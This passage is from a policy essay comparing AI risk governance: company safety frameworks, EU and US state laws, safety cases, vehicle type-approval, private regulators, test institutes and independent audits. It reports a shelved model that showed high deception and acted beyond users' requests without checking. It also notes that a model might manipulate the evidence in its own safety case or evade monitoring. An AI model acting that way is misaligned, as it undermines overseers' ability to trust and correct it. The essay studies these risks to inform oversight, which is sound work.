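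OpenAI had loosened its policy a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new policy it would release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. In 2026 it became stricter. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began to require stronger evidence throughout training that models act as intended and accept human oversight. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which, by the company's account, dates from 2023. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI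 says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

Google DeepMind mostly tightened its policy. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds another set of capability levels that the company tracks in some areas. The commentary on version 3.1 also praises a higher security standard, but criticizes the new governance section as thin and the whole framework as still reliant on internal judgment.

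Both Anthropic and OpenAI have thus made their acceptable level of risk depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's argument for this is reasonable, but it is also a good argument against letting each company set its own level. A car has to stop within 70 metres however bad other manufacturers' brakes are, and complying puts no carmaker at a disadvantage because the rule binds all of them. Anthropic comes close to agreeing when it writes that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

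### How legislators adopted the model

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and to evaluate the models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It sets no acceptable level of risk, and the Commission has not yet requested the standardised protocols that providers are supposed to use.

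A voluntary Code of Practice endorsed by the Commission fills part of the gap. Its Safety and Security chapter closely resembles a frontier safety framework. Companies that sign the Code define tiers of risk, explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with both the Code and Californian law, has a section on the "systemic risk acceptance determination". It sets tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

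The European Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, following it brings no presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as "unique to harmonised standards". That is probably for the best, because the developers' limits are based on little agreed method.

California first considered a stricter, outcome-based rule. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. In a dispute, a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The bill's successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess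 their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned deploying models that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 replaces the ban with duties close to California's. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

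| Rule | Main duty | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The Act leaves it open |
| Code of Practice | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The developer, which must justify its criteria |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Release no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | In a dispute, a court |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer |
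| RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report incidents | The developer |

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) rates laws by whether an independent evaluator with the usual access could check the claims each law relies on. Seth and Sankarapu find that Article 55 would be partly checkable if developers opened up their systems under agreed protocols. They give SB 53 their worst rating. In their view, it kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but removed the means of verifying them, such as a third-party safety determination.

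They overstate the retreat by listing civil penalties among the things SB 53 dropped. SB 53 has penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company that breaks its own framework. Their rating also fits the claim that a model poses no catastrophic risk better than it fits the duty that SB 53 imposes. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips a model, California can prove the breach by comparing the promise with the company's records. Proving an "unreasonable risk" under SB 1047 would have been harder.

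However, a precise promise creates more legal exposure than a vague one, so companies have a reason to write vaguely. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. And the best-known policies may not be the ones that have legal force. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and the promise to pause that it dropped was in a policy it describes as voluntary. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the older *Preparedness Framework*.

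### Safety cases

Some developers and researchers want to replace lists of tests with safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for example that releasing a model won't make a biological attack significantly more likely. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks a certain skill or that safeguards stop people from using that skill, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the claim with the weakest support.

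The main attraction of safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that can't produce a convincing argument can't proceed, so missing evidence counts against the developer, whereas under a presumption of conformity it counts against the authority. Safety cases also suit a field without agreed tests, since the developer can use whatever evidence fits the claim and change it when better methods appear.

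Anthropic now structures its industry recommendations around such arguments. To argue that AI systems won't commit serious sabotage, it expects developers to start with a fairly simple claim that the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage unnoticed. Once models improve and that claim no longer holds, a developer would need some combination of restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Once AI does much of the research behind the safety case, the developer also has to consider that a model may have manipulated the evidence.

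OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Bu (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure that OpenAI is introducing. After a team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff fail to respond to a priority safety alert in time, the training pauses automatically.

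The dissent and the vetoes are improvements on a report that nobody has to challenge, but everyone with a veto works for the company. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but someone still has to decide when the developer has met it, and the reviewers have no agreed measure of how strong an argument must be. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when it warns that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

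### Do frameworks bind the companies that write them?

Critics object that developers are assessing their own work. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its safeguards adequate, and a vague framework lets it do so without breaking any promise. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework's sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

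The best reply is that companies have acted against their own commercial interests. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). A company that only wanted a clean test result would probably not have looked so hard for problems, and would not have given up a flagship product over what it found.

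This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the published framework did so. Deception is not among the three risks that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks, and OpenAI had already announced in August that it needed to go beyond that document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does have tiers for loss of control, which might cover a deceptive model, but OpenAI explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders don't know how much deception the bar allows or how close the model came, and without that information they can't tell whether the next model clears the same bar or a lower one. California could hold OpenAI to the bar only if the company wrote it into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

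## A public authority should set the test and approve the product: vehicle type-approval

Before a manufacturer may sell a type of car in Europe, a public authority must certify that it passes tests that governments have agreed on and published. This procedure, called type-approval, has governed European cars for decades. People who want a public authority to examine AI systems before release usually take it as their model.

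### The case for approval before sale

Under type-approval, missing evidence keeps a product off the market. A manufacturer that can't show that its brakes work gets no certificate, and the authority doesn't have to prove that the brakes are bad. When a provider assesses its own system under the AI Act, an authority with doubts has to find the fault while the system is in use, perhaps after it has wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants.

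The acceptable level is also public. Insurers, rivals and buyers can look up the maximum stopping distance allowed for a car, and anyone who thinks the limit is too lenient can see which governments agreed to it. Every manufacturer takes the same test, so buyers can compare the results. The authority that issues a certificate can also withdraw it, which stops further sales without the authority first having to convince a court that the product has hurt someone.

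The main drawback is that somebody has to write the test first. If no test exists, the authority must either keep a possibly useful product off the road or approve it on other evidence. Regulators faced this choice when software began driving vehicles.

### From application to recall

The system is based on a 1958 United Nations agreement. Its member countries write common vehicle regulations, and a country that applies a regulation accepts the approvals that other members grant under it. In the EU, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets out a full approval procedure that uses both the UN rules and the EU's own.

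A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one EU country, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the KBA in Germany. It submits documents and a representative vehicle, and the authority's technical service runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them. If the vehicle passes, the authority issues a certificate that is valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer then supplies each car it sells with a declaration that the car matches the approved type.

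The authority keeps checking that the factory still builds the car that passed. These checks are called conformity of production. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, an authority that withdraws an approval must notify the other countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer must report every change to the approved type, and the authority decides whether the change needs more tests or a new approval. An identification number lets inspectors see which software version a car is running.

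Market surveillance covers cars after sale. National authorities take vehicles from the market and test them again. Each EU country must carry out at least one such test for every 40,000 new vehicles it registered the year before. The European Commission can run its own tests, order a recall across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Self-certification in the United States

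American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. Many of these standards have tests as exact as the European ones, but no federal authority examines the cars before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys cars from dealers and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

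The duty to fix defects is outcome-based, and it is useful where no standard exists. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. No federal standard set a test for attentiveness, so NHTSA had spent more than two years building its case from crashes. Tesla changed the software, but four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the change was enough.

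Self-certification gets new technology onto the road sooner, and the government doesn't have to understand every product in advance. But the regulator often learns of a failure from people harmed by it. A recall also works best when the regulator can specify what repair would be sufficient, which again requires a test.

### Volkswagen and the published test

Emissions are an exception to American self-certification, because carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a car. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for diesel cars that broke the law, and the way it did so is the basis for the best-known objection to approval by test.

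A laboratory emissions test runs the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect the test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software, including many that European authorities had approved.

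Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting three diesel cars with portable equipment and measuring their emissions on the road. In the results, published in 2014, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California pressed it for an explanation.

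Publishing a test in advance is fair to manufacturers, but it also helps dishonest ones prepare to cheat. The EU kept the laboratory test and added one that is harder to recognise. Since September 2017, new car types have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads, in ordinary traffic and over a range of temperatures and altitudes.

The portable instruments used in the more realistic test are less exact than laboratory ones, and manufacturers wanted time to adapt, so the EU loosened the pass mark. At first, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The factor fell to 1.43 for new types in 2020. The scandal also led to Regulation 2018/858, which provides for fines and for tests of cars already on the market.

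Manufacturers do game tests, but a public authority that controls the test can change it for everyone. It also needs a way to detect the gaming. In this case, the first evidence came from a university, not from the authorities that had issued the certificates.

### A careful driver in numbers

Traditionally, a person drove the vehicle during tests. In braking trials a test driver presses the pedal, and a driving examiner decides separately whether members of the public are fit to drive. Once software did the driving, the approval authority had to assess both the car and how well the software drove it, and it had no method for assessing the driving.

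UNECE's vehicle forum first responded with Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and in some versions change lanes, on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The person in the driver's seat may do other things but must take over when the system signals. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. In December 2021 the KBA approved a Mercedes-Benz system under it.

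Like the braking rule, Regulation 157 starts with a general duty. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives guidance that a collision is preventable if a "competent and careful" human driver could have avoided it, and describes that driver in numbers. The driver notices a car in the next lane once it strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Recognising the danger takes 0.4 seconds, and starting to brake takes another 0.75. Deceleration then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared. The annex also includes a second model, in which the driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk. A tester can simulate either driver in a given situation and see whether the crash happens.

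For a car that cuts in from the next lane, the regulation has a direct formula. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If *v* is that closing speed in metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

The first term is the braking distance divided by the closing speed, *v*, which gives a time. A car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs *v*²/(2 × 6) metres to lose a closing speed of *v*. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes work fully.

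Suppose an automated car is travelling at 80 km/h and another car pulls in ahead of it at 60. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, and the threshold is

$$\frac{5.56}{12} + 0.35 = 0.81 \text{ seconds}$$

At that closing speed, 0.81 seconds equals a gap of about 4.5 metres. The automated car fails if the gap is wider than that and it still hits the other car. The tester measures the gap when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the gap is smaller, the system does not have to avoid the crash, but it must not switch itself off.

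This is a proper pass mark, and two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same car. It is less certain that the regulation's two driver models represent a careful human driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, note that nobody had compared the models with what people do in real emergencies. They took 38 near-crashes from recorded American driving, in which another car cut in, and simulated how each model would have responded. The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The second braked much earlier than people did and seemed to overreact to small sideways movements.

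A manufacturer could therefore use the first model to excuse a crash that an ordinary driver would have avoided. The error was found because the regulation gives the reaction times. Nobody could have run the same check on a rule that only required "appropriate" robustness.

### From single tests to a body of evidence

Regulation 157 can manage with a short list of dangerous situations because it applies to one kind of road. A driverless shuttle in a city also meets cyclists, roadworks and police officers waving it on, and no committee could write a formula for each. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) deals with such vehicles. It covers those that work within a set area or on a set route, and those that park themselves. The regulation keeps some numerical tests and adds several other kinds of evidence:

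| Evidence | Who produces it | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concept: an argument, with hazard analyses, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | Manufacturer | Assesses the argument and makes spot checks |
| Safety management system | Manufacturer | Audits it and issues a certificate for up to three years |
| Simulation | Manufacturer | Judges whether the simulator is credible |
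| Track and road tests | Technical service or manufacturer | Conducts or witnesses a minimum set, and can add more |
| Reports from vehicles in service | Manufacturer | Compares them with the evidence given at approval |

The numerical tests resemble those for lane keeping. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who steps out in full view at up to 5 km/h. It may not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something harmless, such as a manhole cover. The cut-in rule is stricter than the one in Regulation 157, because it is based on a system that reacts within 0.1 seconds and reaches full braking 0.3 seconds later. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the threshold falls from 0.81 to 0.71 seconds. It rises to 1.32 seconds if passengers are standing or unbelted, since hard braking would knock them over.

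The authority chooses the exact combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes the Volkswagen method harder to repeat. It also has testers introduce faults to see how the vehicle handles them. Simulation can supplement the physical tests, but an authority is not allowed to approve a vehicle on simulation alone.

These tests sample a few situations. Overall, the vehicle must be "free of unreasonable safety risks", which the regulation defines as no more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. The manufacturer sets the criteria for judging whether the vehicle meets this standard. A footnote suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for all situations together.

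For a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 12 hours a day, this works out as

$$1{,}000 \times 12 \times 365 \times 10^{-7} \approx 0.44$$

deaths a year, or about one every two years and three months. The footnote calls the figure "indicative" and lets the manufacturer use another measure if it can show that this also leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. No practical amount of test driving before launch could confirm so low a rate, so the authority has to rely on the argument and then on the reports from service. The manufacturer must report critical events, such as crashes with injuries, without delay, certain other problems within a month, and everything on a prescribed list once a year.

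Vehicle approval now shares part of the gap in AI law, because a manufacturer that writes its own acceptance criteria is in a similar position to an AI provider under the draft standard on risk management. But the manufacturer must satisfy an outside authority before it sells anything, and it must either meet a published figure or explain why it doesn't. One provision limits the authority's power by barring it, when it assesses a simulation, from replacing the manufacturer's judgment of the simulation team's competence with its own.

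On 24 June 2026 UNECE's forum extended the same approach well beyond Europe by adopting two texts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 sets rules for approving cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles that drive themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. It belongs to the 1958 system of mutual recognition. The other text, a parallel Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries outside that system, including the United States. Those countries can write it into their own law and keep self-certification.

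Both texts put more weight on the manufacturer's organisation. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after launch. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management (session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) also describes the safety case as the core of the regulation.

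A safety management system is a process-based requirement, the kind that Coglianese and Crum recommend for AI. Vehicle regulators have used numerical tests for much longer than AI regulators have, but they still turned to process requirements when the product became too complex to test exhaustively. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as a final validation of the technology. Regulation 157 took effect about seven months after its adoption, and on the same timetable No. 185 would take effect in January 2027.

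Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The secretary must take account of a statement of safety principles, which the Act requires to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act contains no reaction times, death rates or test procedure. Ministers must set out the principles separately, consult on them and put the statement before Parliament. The government began gathering evidence for the statement in June 2025, and at that time planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

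The Act is firmer about access. Ministers can demand information from the company behind an authorised vehicle, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and appoint inspectors to investigate incidents. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime. These powers would help an authority discover that a vehicle is dangerous, but the authority would still need a way to decide whether a fairly good vehicle drives as safely as a careful human.

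### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the RDW became the first European authority to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. The car steers, accelerates and brakes. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must pay attention and remain responsible. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance also makes the driver responsible at all times.

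Existing rules did not cover everything the system does. In such cases, Regulation 2018/858 lets one country provisionally approve a new technology for its own territory if the manufacturer shows at least an equivalent level of safety. Other countries may accept the approval, and the Commission can extend it to the whole EU after a vote by member states. "At least equivalent" is an outcome-based rule that specifies no test, so the quality of the approval depends on the evidence the authority accepts.

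Tesla had given the RDW its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers soon called misleading marketing, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). The RDW replied that Tesla had not supplied misleading data (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)). Another laboratory could check a stopping distance by repeating the measurement, but outsiders can't easily tell how much weight the RDW gave Tesla's statistics relative to its own tests, because approval files are largely confidential.

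A manufacturer chooses the authority it applies to and pays for the work, which raises a further doubt. This matters less when the test is fixed, because a lenient authority can't change the length of a braking track. But if the authority has to decide how much evidence is enough, the manufacturer can bargain over the examination itself. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, describes emails in which Tesla pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The emails are good evidence that Tesla tried to bargain, though not in themselves that the RDW gave in.

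Tesla's approved system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, which means driving at 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. In November the RDW approved changes that cut the margin to 10 per cent, or 55 km/h on that street. Tesla had requested the changes, according to Afonso (2026), *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50% as Dutch*. A driverless shuttle under Regulation 2022/1426 must comply with traffic rules and undergo a test with different speed signs. With driver assistance, the law can leave the driver responsible for obeying the limit, even when the software chooses the speed.

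The next decision is at EU level, and member states may vote on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving across the EU based on a single national approval. Mutual recognition saves everyone from repeating the same test, but when the first authority has relied on judgment, the other countries are accepting that judgment and have good reason to ask for the evidence.

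### Waymo's record in the United States

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, developed under the American system. No federal authority certified its driving before launch, although California and some other states require permits. According to Waymo's own analyses, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places.

The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Waymo's cars drive on particular streets in particular cities, so a national average would be the wrong comparison, and the company has to estimate how people drive in the same places. But NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, so outsiders can check part of the count. A large advantage would also remain even if the comparison were off by a fair amount. This is much stronger evidence of safety than any approval test could have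 provided before launch, and Waymo could gather it only by carrying passengers.

A driverless vehicle that performs well on average can still perform badly in particular situations, such as roadworks marked with signs and cones, or an officer ordering traffic to stop. The EU's regulation requires a test of each of these situations before approval if it falls within the vehicle's intended use. A few successful runs would not rule out a mistake at a later road closure, but a car that ignored the cones would fail the test before it carried any passengers.

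## Outside auditors and public test institutes should check the evidence

Outsiders can check part of Waymo's record because a federal agency collects crash reports. They can check much less about general-purpose AI models because most of the evidence about risk stays inside the companies. Some people propose licensing private firms to examine that evidence and requiring developers to hire them. Others want governments to run their own laboratories, which would develop ways to measure AI systems and then test them.

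### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that licensed private firms should check AI companies. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that such firms would check.

Hadfield and Clark start from two problems. Legislatures can't translate general requirements into technical ones quickly enough, so they hand the job to standards bodies. But those bodies are unelected, and many of the choices are political. Engineers could write safety standards for steamboat boilers in the 1830s without much public debate because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People agree less about what makes a hiring tool unfair, and Hadfield and Clark think it is wrong for a technical committee to settle that question by choosing a statistical measure of bias.

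Under their proposal, the government sets the required outcome, which can be a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified disadvantage for protected groups in hiring. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, devise methods for achieving it and apply for a licence. Anyone who builds or uses AI in that field must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch. The private regulator may write rules, demand data, run tests and, where the government authorises it, collect fines. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence.

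The main attraction is that firms would have a reason to invest in better or cheaper tests, because they could sell them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such technology itself. They also expect that competition would not harm the public, because regulators would compete on cost and efficiency while their licences required them all to provide the same level of protection.

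That works only if the government can tell whether a regulator delivers the protection. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes under each regulator. This is much harder in Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example, which concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The aim is to keep models from helping people make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attacks, and would decide for itself what that standard means.

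This would be better than letting developers set their own limits, because a public body would decide how much confidence is enough. But the experts would have no agreed test either, and biological attacks are too rare for them to rank the red-teaming companies by counting attacks. If the experts can't tell a strict company from a lenient one, developers have an incentive to hire the lenient one.

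Governments can write numerical tests for AI if they settle for something easy to measure. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI under which developers keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Any competent tester can apply this test, but it reveals little about whether a determined user could get an answer to a forbidden question by rewording it repeatedly.

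### The British and American institutes

Public test institutes exist partly to develop better measurements. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It grew out of a task force that started with £100 million and is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests advanced models, often before release, does its own research and publishes evaluation software for others to use. The institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. It is not a regulator, cannot block a release and does not certify models as safe.

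The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The department told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to serve as the industry's main contact in government for testing. It also works through voluntary agreements. In 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, less than a tenth of the British institute's starting budget.

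A public institute earns no fees from the companies it tests, so it has less to lose by publishing an unwelcome result. It can also use secret weapons information that no company should have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. A public institute can help by putting every developer's model through the same test.

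However, Hadfield and Clark note that neither country requires companies to use its institute's tests. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill also has to consider whether a harsh report will lead the company to deny it access to the next model.

### What a checker can see

A checker's conclusions depend heavily on what the company lets it examine. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access, which an auditor can combine:

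| Access | What the checker gets | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | That a fault exists, once it finds an example |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Full use of the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Whether an ability returns after retraining, and some of what happens inside the model |
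| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Whether the company's tests were sound and it followed its own procedures |

The difference between black-box and white-box access matters most for dangerous abilities. A model may fail to explain how to make a toxin because it lacks the ability, or because its developer trained it to refuse. The outputs look much the same. With white-box access, a checker can retrain the model slightly to remove the refusals and test whether it has the ability. Companies worry that a checker could leak the weights, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out that auditors can work on the company's own machines without taking a copy.

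METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, has worked with several kinds of access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence METR used in an earlier review of an Anthropic report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With material like this, a reviewer can find a weak argument but has to trust the company about the facts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR could also use each company's most capable internal models and read their unedited chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

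### Auditors in Illinois and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. As in California and New York, developers write their own safety frameworks, so the auditors will probably spend most of their time checking whether a company followed its own framework. The company will presumably pay the auditors.

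The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the standards require. In accounting, internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its own work in order. An auditor can check whether the right person approved a release, for example, without assessing whether the model was safe.

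### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

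A METR assessment from November shows what outside checking can achieve. It examined Anthropic's threshold for an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

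The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

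METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

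Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and identify the findings they affected, but it complained that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because detailed evidence of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same.

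Anthropic has a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. That is hard to reconcile with the criteria Anthropic published a month later, which call for evaluators who don't depend on the company financially or operationally.

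### OpenAI's four assessors

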